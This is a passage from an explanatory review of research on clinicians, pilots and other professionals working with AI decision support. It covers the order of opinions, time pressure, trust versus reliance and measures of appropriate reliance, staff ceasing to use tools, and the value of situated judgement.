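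Physicians using AI did not repeat this success in the ALLIANCE trial. Knitza and colleagues randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with either their usual resources or Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in Europe as a medical product. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports from the preprint that the physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 33.3 percent of cases with the software and 35.0 percent without it. The software alone also scored 33.3 percent, so the results showed neither augmentation nor synergy.

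The ALLIANCE physicians first gave a diagnosis without any help. *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Yesil Science's summary of the preprint, reports that accuracy then rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent in the software group and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent in the group with ordinary tools. Without the control group, the software group's 11-point gain would have seemed to come from Prof. Valmed, but looking things up in the usual way helped just as much.

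With the software, physicians took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Equal accuracy in less than half the time could be valuable in a busy department. But physicians using the software were 57 percent confident on average, while only 33 percent of their diagnoses were right. Confident doctors may order fewer of the tests that would expose a mistake.

ALLIANCE used three rare conditions from published case reports, so it can't show how the software would do with common complaints. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The trial conflicts less with the student trial than it may seem to, because a team has little to gain from software that is wrong two times out of three.

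### Who gives an opinion first

A collaboration protocol sets when people see the AI's output and who makes the final decision. In an AI-first protocol, the person sees the AI's advice along with the case, while in a human-first protocol, the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice and may then revise that answer. The human-first protocol is slower, but it lets the person form an opinion independently of the AI.

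Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the AI should give its view before or after the physician, using 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In both groups, once the physician and the AI had each given their views, the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians averaged 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). GPT-4 alone averaged 87 percent, not significantly different from either group.

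Both groups beat a baseline of 75 percent, which was the human-first group's score before its physicians saw the AI's output. That group's 6.8-point improvement is therefore a before-and-after comparison without a control group. In ALLIANCE, a second look with only ordinary tools raised scores. A second look probably helped less here, because the physicians had already used such tools for their first answers, but the trial can't separate its effect from the AI's. The comparison between the AI-first group and the baseline doesn't have this problem.

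Human-first protocols may not produce two independent opinions when the AI is a language model. Everett and colleagues asked the physicians to paste their own answers into the system, which was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of human-first cases but 3 percent of AI-first cases. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the AI stayed too close to the physician's opinion because it received that first. Software could prevent this by storing the AI's answer before sending it the physician's.

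In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) describe another protocol, displacement, which keeps the first person and the AI apart. The AI checks the first person's decision in the background. If it disagrees, a second person looks at the case without being told about the disagreement, and the majority then decides. In four medical tasks, displacement was the most accurate protocol for MRI scans (87 percent), X-rays (89 percent) and endoscopy (85 percent). The ordinary AI-first protocol was the most accurate for electrocardiograms (82 percent).

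The 100 cases show why displacement can work. The clinician and the AI agree in 71 cases, and 68 of those answers are right. If a second clinician, also right 80 percent of the time, settles the other 29, the team will get about 23 more right, for a total of 91. This estimate is optimistic, because disputed cases are probably harder than average for the second clinician too. In an emergency, a second clinician may not be available. The protocol also uses more staff, so an evaluator should compare it with two clinicians working without AI.

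### Time pressure

The language-model trials measured how long people took but did not test how they decide when time is short. Time pressure can change how the order of opinions affects a decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews three experiments on this. In the first, people saw a risk prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the second, people decided first and then saw a recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. Together, these results suggest that people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever opinion came first. In the third, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the recommendation came before their own decision. None of the participants were experts in the tasks.

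Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 experts from six American health systems, all of them surgeons, physicians or other practitioners with trauma training. They adapted 12 cases from the records of a children's hospital. In each case, participants listened to a narrated report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding which life-saving interventions the child needed. The analysis covered two of these interventions, blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

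Each participant worked on three cases without AI and three with an information synthesis, a display that collected vital signs and examination findings as the narrator reported them. In the other six cases, the display also showed risk estimates and recommendations when the narration ended. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, so that 9 of the 12 recommendations each participant saw were correct.

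| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Synthesis plus recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Synthesis plus recommendation against synthesis | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants were right in about 55 percent of decisions without AI and in about two-thirds with the full display. This is augmentation, but they would have been right in 75 percent if they had always followed the recommendations. Neither kind of support made people slower.

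It is less clear that the recommendations themselves produced the gain. The third comparison in the table is compatible with no effect. Participants did about as well with wrong recommendations as with correct ones, which suggests they were not simply following them. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the participant moved on to the next case before it appeared. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the recommendation in only 15 of the 306.

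The two displays were also identical until the narration ended, yet final answers chosen before then were right 64 percent of the time in the recommendation condition and 55 percent in the synthesis condition. Part of this gap arises because participants who later corrected an early mistake no longer count among the early answers. The rest may be chance. Mastrianni and colleagues offer another explanation for the overall gain. They suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people stop and think, whether or not it was correct, and some participants described doing so.

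Mastrianni and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how accurate a recommendation is and how early it comes. In about half of the decisions, participants chose an initial answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, but before the examination findings. A recommendation at that moment could stop a team from preparing a transfusion that the child doesn't need, but it would rest on less information and be wrong more often. Waiting for more information would make the advice more accurate, but the team may already have acted by then. The experiment tested only late recommendations, so it can't show the best time to give one.

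Eighteen participants took the recommendations into account and twelve ignored them. One surgeon objected that many such decisions "are based on values and not data". Others worried about what colleagues or a court might think if they overrode the system. An average improvement can therefore hide differences within a trauma team, where one doctor may rely on the display and another may disregard it.

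### Recommendations and continuous support in the cockpit

A second experiment with experts tested whether support before an emergency works better than advice during it. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, where each had to choose an alternative airport in three situations. All of them had a table of nearby airports, and one group of eight had only that. A second group also received ranked recommendations once the emergency began. A third had continuous support, in which the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. The fourth had continuous support followed by recommendations.

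The AI's effect on decision speed varied with the urgency of the situation. After an engine failure, which was moderately urgent, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided faster than those with the plain table, by 85 to 119 seconds on average, although the difference for recommendations alone was only marginally significant. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with the plain table checked little besides the nearest airport, so they decided about as quickly as those with recommendations or continuous support alone. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was also only marginally significant. Many of them had already picked out an airport for an urgent landing, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their choice. When the destination airport closed, which left plenty of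 time, the AI made no measurable difference to speed.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately included a misleading recommendation in the airport closure scenario. The system recommended Hanover, which looked like a good choice but was filling up with other diverted flights, and the system did not take traffic into account. With the plain table, 1 of 8 pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with 6 of 8 with recommendations, 4 with continuous support and 3 with both. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, and with groups this small, the true increase in risk could be anything from negligible to very large. Continuous support also marked slightly wet runways at other airports in red, which put some pilots off even though they considered the runways safe.

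The pilots disagreed about recommendations much as the trauma staff did. Of the 32 pilots, 17 found them helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All 32 accepted the highlights. Thirty said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided.

### The timing of advice

The pilot study varied the kind of support as well as its timing. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tried to examine timing more directly. Seventeen participants watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and had about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's classification. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other.

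When the advice was right, participants scored 87 percent with the fast AI and 90 percent with the slow one. When it was wrong, they scored 50 percent with the fast AI and 61 percent with the slow one. The researchers then simulated teams by pooling the answers of people who had worked separately. When the advice was wrong, simulated teams of eight scored 100 percent with the slow AI but only 74 percent with the fast one. Pooling corrects mistakes that different people make on different cases, so it helps less when the same bad advice leads everyone to make the same mistake.

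Baker and colleagues describe the response to the fast AI as blind compliance, but that term is too strong for the figures. With only two possible answers, someone who blindly followed wrong advice would score zero, not 50 percent. The fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of early advice from the effect of less reliable advice. To isolate timing, an experiment would have to show the same advice to comparable people at different times.

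### From vignettes to live work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators or from vignettes, which are short written or narrated cases. Their main advantage is that researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and see what happens, which would be unethical with a real patient. Researchers can also give everyone the same case and settle the reference answer beforehand.

However, the writer of a vignette selects its facts in advance. A physician scripted the trauma cases, so participants did not have to notice that a finding was missing or ask for it. If the pilots are right that software helps most with gathering information, a vignette that supplies all the facts will miss much of that benefit, as well as the harm from errors in the information the software collects.

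The mix of cases is artificial too. Mastrianni and colleagues chose borderline cases because advice could make a difference in them, and half of these cases needed the intervention. In an ordinary month, far more decisions are obvious, so the average benefit per patient would be smaller. The study could also miss any harm from false alarms that interrupt staff during easy cases.

People may also act differently from how they say they would. Before the simulator study, four professional pilots discussed the heart attack scenario and said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, partly because they preferred to stay in Europe. In the simulator, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. Decisions in the simulator may likewise differ from those on a real flight, where a second pilot, the airline and air traffic control all have a say.

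Some of these differences can make AI look worse in studies than it would be in practice. Participants in a one-hour study have little chance to learn a system's weaknesses, while staff who use it for a year might learn to use it well. They might also stop paying attention to it. Live trials are the way to find out. In the two from emergency dispatch, the Copenhagen alerts had no clear benefit and the Swedish markings had a modest one. An institution can use vignettes to find out which wrong recommendations its staff fail to catch, then run simulations with whole teams, and finally show the advice in a random half of live cases. In the other half, staff should have their usual tools and the same opportunity to reconsider their decisions, so that corrections they would have made anyway aren't attributed to the software.

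## Trust, reliance and why they differ

A live trial can show that advice makes no difference to decisions without showing why. Staff may distrust the software, trust it but lack the time to open it, or follow its good and bad advice equally often. Each problem needs a different remedy. The easiest way to look for the cause is to ask staff how much they trust the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports that research on human-AI decisions has mainly measured trust, even though recent evidence suggests that these measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

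### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's 2004 review gave the field its standard account of how much people should trust a machine. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much may rely on it where it fails, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did, while those who trust it too little may turn down good help.

Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Suppose a sepsis model's alerts are right 60 percent of the time on medical wards and 20 percent after surgery, with half of the alerts coming from each setting. A nurse who expects 40 percent of alerts to be right in both settings is well calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but she trusts the model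 too little on medical wards and too much after surgery.

In Lee and See's account, people base their trust on how a system has performed, what they understand of how it works, and what they believe its designers intended. Trust then influences reliance, but so do workload, the effort of using the system and people's confidence in their own ability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

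What people report about relying on an AI is only loosely related to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the questionnaire answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

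The difference between trust and reliance matters most after a system has made mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a 2026 review, found that when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently fall with it. Few of the studies it covered measured reliance after a system's performance had declined, so the evidence is thin. Still, if a hospital surveys its staff after a faulty software update and finds that they trust the system less, it should not assume that they have started to check its output.

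### Why more trust is a poor goal

In the example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the clinician and the AI were both right in 68 and disagreed in 29, of which the AI had 17 right and the clinician 12. Suppose that the clinician can't tell good advice from bad and sides with the AI in a share p of the disagreements, whoever is right. The team's score is then

correct decisions = 68 + 17p + 12(1 − p) = 80 + 5p

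More trust helps here because the score rises with p. To that extent, those who argue that people should defer to a more accurate system are right.

The gain depends on the AI being more accurate than the clinician. If the AI were right in only 70 cases, and its errors were still independent of the clinician's, the formula would become 80 − 10p, and more trust would make the team less accurate. A hospital often doesn't know which formula applies to its patients, since the same product can perform well in one place and badly in another. Even with the more accurate AI, trust alone can't raise the team above 85 correct cases; the clinician also has to follow good advice more often than bad.

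Trust can also increase without any improvement in the system. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed the bias.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

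To measure whether people follow the right advice, an evaluator needs to know what they would have done without it. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that use the person's answer before and after seeing the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

switching ratio = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

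holding ratio = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Researchers usually call the switching ratio relative AI reliance and the holding ratio relative self-reliance. In the 100 cases, the switching ratio has a denominator of 17 and the holding ratio has a denominator of 12. The table compares four clinicians who begin with the same answers and see the same advice.

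| Clinician | Switches to right advice (of 17) | Holds against wrong advice (of 12) | Final answers that agree with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 17 | 0 | 100 | 85 |
| Follows selectively | 10 | 7 | 86 | 85 |
| Follows mostly bad advice | 3 | 0 | 86 | 71 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 12 | 71 | 80 |

The clinician who always follows the AI and the one who follows it selectively are both right 85 times, but the first has a switching ratio of 100 percent and a holding ratio of zero, while the second has ratios of 59 and 58 percent. If the AI were right in only 70 cases, the clinician who always follows it would also be right in 70. The selective clinician would be right in about 78 if both of that clinician's ratios stayed the same.

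The rate of agreement is also a poor summary. The clinician who follows selectively and the one who follows mostly bad advice both end up agreeing with the AI 86 times, but the selective clinician is right in 14 more cases.

A high switching ratio doesn't by itself show good judgement, since anyone can reach 100 percent by always following the AI, so the two ratios have to be read together. The selective clinician followed the AI in 59 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 42 percent of those where it was wrong. This gap of 17 percentage points is a sign of some ability to tell good advice from bad, since the expected gap for someone who decided by coin toss would be zero.

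Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and about half used these ratios. Most of the others used an older method that counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance whenever the advice was also wrong. By this method, the selective clinician over-relied on the AI in 8 of the 15 cases where it was wrong. But in 3 of those 8 cases, she had the wrong answer before she saw the advice, so the AI did not mislead her.

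The ratios have practical drawbacks. People must commit to an answer before they see the advice, which a dispatcher in the middle of a call may not have time to do. Relevant cases are also scarce. If 12 of a clinician's 100 cases are relevant and the clinician holds in 7 of them, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 85 percent. An evaluator would have to pool results from many people or collect many more cases. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay participants, so there are few figures from professionals to compare with.

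The ratios are still useful for judging explanations, because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised the switching ratio compared with feature-based ones, but lowered the holding ratio compared with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals running from about 1 percent or less to 25 percent or more.

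When an AI is usually right, a single score for appropriate reliance can rise just because people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of trials without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

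### Trust ratings and real performance

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of a system predict how well they perform with it. Participants saw pictures of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was designed to be wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its answers with four pictures of similar plates for half of the plates, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

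One experiment used a proxy task, a stand-in for the real decision, in which 183 online workers predicted what the AI would answer. They trusted the AI more when it explained its answers with example pictures (3.55 on a five-point scale, against 3.40 for ingredient lists), and 62 percent preferred that version. In the other experiment, 102 workers judged the plates of food themselves, 65 of them with explanations. Trust was higher with ingredient lists (3.68, against 3.44 for example pictures), and 63 percent preferred the lists. A developer who tested only the proxy task would have chosen the version that people liked less when making the real decision.

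Participants preferred the ingredient lists but made more mistakes with them when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they were right 48 percent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 percent with example pictures. They did about equally well with both kinds of explanation when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people accepted the AI's answers without checking.

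Participants rated their trust in the AI higher with explanations than without them (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also right more often (74 percent against 68). Higher trust therefore went with better average accuracy, but also with less success at catching the AI's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the main reason for keeping a person in charge. The participants knew little about the subject, and those without AI were right 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Experts who could check the AI's answer against their own knowledge might behave differently.

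In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, and 8 of them preferred the example pictures, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers think that talking made participants examine the explanations more carefully than they otherwise would have. Think-aloud interviews, a common alternative to questionnaires, may therefore make a system look safer than it will be when people work with it in silence.

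### Physicians and a misleading classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice from their own patients' results that an AI was wrong. Across two online experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. After each decision, they immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive, but both groups responded to it in the same way.

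| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
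| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer patients in the group with the "less sensitive" label, and about five of those ten would have recovered only with the drug. In the second, the physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients and believed it worked.

Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who gave it higher ratings did not follow its labels measurably more. With about 100 people, the experiment could have missed a weak link between reported trust and reliance. Even so, a hospital could not have used these ratings to find the physicians who most needed a warning.

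The result also suggests that finding out what happened to their patients may not be enough to teach people when to trust an AI. These physicians got feedback at once, but to test the labels, they had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and about five of them recovered. Because the physicians followed the labels, they had few of the cases they needed to test them. A hospital that pooled the results of all its doctors would be much more likely to notice a wrong classification.

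Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have behaved sensibly, since they knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to consult, and had no particular reason to doubt the AI. Doctors are generally right to follow an established classification unless they have good grounds to reject it. The effectiveness ratings are harder to excuse, because a doctor can follow a protocol and still report accurately that the drug isn't working. The same researchers had found this pattern among internet users in 2025, in a version of the experiment that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, so the problem may be deference to labels in general.

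### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

The physicians had no indication of which labels to doubt. Many systems come with an overall accuracy figure, which helps users somewhat in deciding how much to trust the system but doesn't show them which cases to check. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this kind of figure with information about the individual case. They recruited 272 people online to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more and learned after every answer whether it was correct. The AI was right in 80 percent of the cases.

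| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's advice | 79.0% |
| Advice and a statement that the AI is right 80 percent of the time | 79.6% |
| Advice and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for that person's group.

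Only the two groups with information about the individual case did significantly better than people without AI, by about two more correct answers out of 40. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more often than advice alone did, but their scores did not improve significantly. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the groups, so a questionnaire would not have shown the benefit.

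Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, use this experiment to recommend that clinical software display its accuracy on similar past cases. They describe this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident, which is a stronger claim than the results reported in 2025 support. The researchers had selected the AI's eight mistakes so that its confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both low for four of them and both misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the advice, participants who also saw either figure followed the wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. On the confident mistakes, participants who saw the accuracy on similar cases followed the advice slightly less often than those who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not significant.

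Information about the individual case is therefore useful only to the extent that it identifies the AI's mistakes. In this study it identified half of them, because the researchers designed it to. A hospital would have to find out what share its own system identifies, and whether it has enough similar past patients with known outcomes to calculate the figure. The participants were also laypeople guessing incomes, so the recommendation for physicians still needs to be tested with physicians.

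### When staff stop using a system

All these experiments showed people the advice. At work, people often have to open a window or type a question to get it, and they may not do so. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The trial lasted four weeks and covered 1,138 patients. One unit of a busy emergency department had access to SHAKED, while a parallel unit worked as usual.

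Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But use fell from 68 percent to 30 percent over the study. With each hour on shift, the odds that a physician would open the software fell by 28 percent (interval 17 to 38). On that estimate, a physician who used it for 68 percent of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 36 percent four hours later. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

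Yesil attributes the decline to tired doctors. That is plausible, but the later hours of a shift may also bring more crowding, more handovers or different patients. Tiredness within a shift would also not explain a decline over four weeks, unless the shifts became harder. The novelty may have worn off. Physicians kept using the system selectively. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation, which suggests that they opened it when they expected it to be worth the time.

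Clinicians may also leave a tool unused because they are confident in their own judgement. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* examined an AI tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Eight months after its introduction, clinicians used it in 47 percent of visits, and a sizeable number skipped it when they felt sure how to manage the patient's complaint. Skipping it saves time when the clinician is right, but a clinician who is confident and wrong misses advice that could have corrected the mistake.

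The switching and holding ratios exclude cases where nobody looked at the advice, so an evaluation has to report separately how often people open it. If the selective clinician in the 100 cases opened the advice for a random 30 percent of them, her expected score would be 81.5 instead of 85, with the same ratios. A hospital that saw only the lower score might replace an accurate model or order training in critical thinking, when it only needed to put the advice on a screen that staff already had open.

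### The case against measuring trust and reliance

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers evaluating clinical software concentrate too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task, which the paper abbreviates to TRAP. All four measures assume that the AI and the clinician are answering the same question and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Sivaraman and colleagues describe four ways this assumption fails.

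First, reliance is often partial. A clinician may follow one part of a recommendation and ignore the rest, or take an idea from it without adopting it. For numerical advice, there is a partial answer to this in a measure called the weight of advice, which some of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's field already use:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) ÷ (advice − first decision)

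If a doctor plans to give 250 ml of fluid, the software recommends 1,000 ml and the doctor then gives 500 ml, the weight of advice is the change the doctor made divided by the change the software recommended, which is 250 ÷ 750, or one third. No such formula exists for a treatment plan with several parts.

The AI may also have a different role in the study than at work. Experiments usually have the clinician review a case and then consider the AI's prediction. In the hospital, the same prediction may arrive as a bedside alert after the clinician has entered the order, when it is no longer needed. Conversely, staff may find a use for information that nobody designed as decision support.

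The AI's task may also be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to do. Some studies conclude that wrong diagnoses from an AI mislead clinicians. Sivaraman and colleagues reply that a wrong suggestion might prompt a further test or an early follow-up appointment, which could still help the patient. They raise this as a possibility rather than a finding, and it is more plausible in a clinic than in a trauma bay, where there may be no time for another test. A study that records only the diagnosis can't show whether it happens.

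Finally, an AI may be valuable in ways nobody planned. Clinicians have used its explanations to talk to patients and to justify decisions to colleagues. Explanations might be worth having for these purposes even if they don't help clinicians rely on the AI appropriately.

Sivaraman and colleagues accept that calibrating trust and reliance is essential when opaque or error-prone systems perform tasks on which lives depend. They want researchers to keep measuring both, but in more realistic conditions. Their position paper reports no new experiment, so it does not establish how often the usual measures lead to wrong conclusions. How much their objection matters depends on the decision. The Swedish dispatchers had to choose between waiting patients, so recording whether they took the system's suggestion captures most of what the software could change. The same record captures much less when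 an intensive care team is adjusting fluids, drugs and a ventilator over several hours.

For that kind of work, Sivaraman and colleagues recommend first deciding which behaviour to measure, then building the most realistic setting possible for it. A radiologist would write a report in free text, as for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. Simulated conversations between doctors and patients, or within a care team, could test whether the software helps people communicate. The study would also follow the clinician's later tasks and goals, such as which tests they order and what treatment they give. Such studies cost more, and the experts who score the reports may disagree.

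They also recommend involving clinicians throughout development, and have found it helpful to let them try working models trained on real data. In their research with intensive care staff, this revealed that the AI's treatment recommendations largely didn't match what the clinicians expected, and the team turned to designing other roles for the AI. They warn against assuming that results from one role carry over to another. A hospital that tests a system as a second opinion and then installs it as an alert would need to evaluate it again.

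## Situated judgement and how to test it

The switching and holding ratios depend on the reference answer. If that answer comes from the protocol, the dispatcher who knew about the closed bridge will have a lower switching ratio than a colleague who followed the advice. To give her credit, an evaluator has to distinguish situated judgement from a hunch.

### Plans, patterns and particulars

The idea owes much to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that a plan is something people draw on while they act, not a program that determines what they do. A canoeist may study rapids from the bank and choose a route, but once she is in the water she has to respond to the current. Suchman also filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, which was designed to infer what they were doing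 from a plan of the copying task. The machine could detect little more than button presses and moving parts, so it had no data on confusion that someone standing next to the users would have noticed. When users did something its designers had not expected, it could give them instructions for the wrong step.

Suchman's account explains why no procedure covers every case, but not how experienced people find a good action quickly. Gary Klein proposed the recognition-primed decision model to explain that. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how Klein's team studied commanders of firefighting companies in the 1980s. The commanders usually came up with only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two.

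Suppose a commander arrives at a house with thick smoke pouring from a ground-floor window at the back. According to the model, she decides in these steps:

1. The scene matches fires she has fought before, and she takes it for a kitchen fire. One action comes to mind, which is to send a crew with a hose through the front door.
2. She imagines the crew doing this. The hall runs past the stairs, and she pictures the flames reaching the stairs before the crew has the fire under control.
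3. She changes the plan by adding a second hose to protect the stairs. When she imagines it again, it works, so she gives the order.
4. If no change had solved the problem, she would have tested the next most plausible action in the same way, perhaps an attack from the back garden.

She was not comparing options, but if software recommended a different action, she would have to compare it with the plan she has already tested in her head.

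Situated judgement is defined by what an answer draws on, whereas intuition is defined by how the answer arrives, quickly and without visible reasoning. The commander's first idea was both situated and intuitive. The dispatcher's decision about the bridge is situated, but she can explain it in one sentence. People also have strong intuitions with no skill behind them. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

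Situated judgement also differs from personal preference. A doctor who gives every patient less fluid than her colleagues would is not responding to anything about the particular patient. Disagreement with the machine does not show situated judgement either, since a clinician may examine the patient carefully and conclude that the advice is right. An evaluator can ask what would have led the person to follow the advice. The dispatcher would answer that she would have followed it if the bridge had been open. If nothing would have changed the person's decision, the cause is probably habit or distrust.

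### The argument for giving it weight

The case for respecting situated judgement in an evaluation has three premises:

1. Practitioners perceive relevant particulars that the system lacks.
2. They use those particulars validly, so their decisions improve.
3. An evaluation can tell valid departures from errors.

If all three are true, departing from the AI's advice is not in itself a mistake. This leaves open how many departures in a given hospital or dispatch centre are justified.

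Good evidence supports the claim that practitioners have information the system lacks. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to decide on screen, with advice from an AI, how to treat sepsis patients. Eleven said that a useful next step would be to gather evidence at the bedside, for example by using an ultrasound scanner or by raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether more fluid would help. Some also wanted to see how ill the patient looked.

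Developers could narrow this gap with richer inputs, which would remove some reasons for overriding the software. A hospital could feed scan results into the model, and a dispatch centre could add live road closures. But some information doesn't exist until someone decides to look for it. There is no leg-raise result, for example, until someone lifts the patient's legs. New kinds of exception also keep turning up. Once the software has data on bridges, the next problem may be a locked gate. Improving the inputs is still worthwhile, but until that happens, the dispatcher will have information that the software lacks.

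### Meehl and the broken leg

Having more information does not guarantee a better decision. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

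One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's usual reasoning every time. This suggests that when the clinicians departed from their usual reasoning, they mostly did so at random. However, the clinicians saw only the test scores, so they had no extra information, comparable to a closed bridge, that the formulas lacked.

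Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague learns that he has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula because a broken leg is too rare for it to include, nobody doubts that the injury happened, and the injury makes the trip very unlikely.

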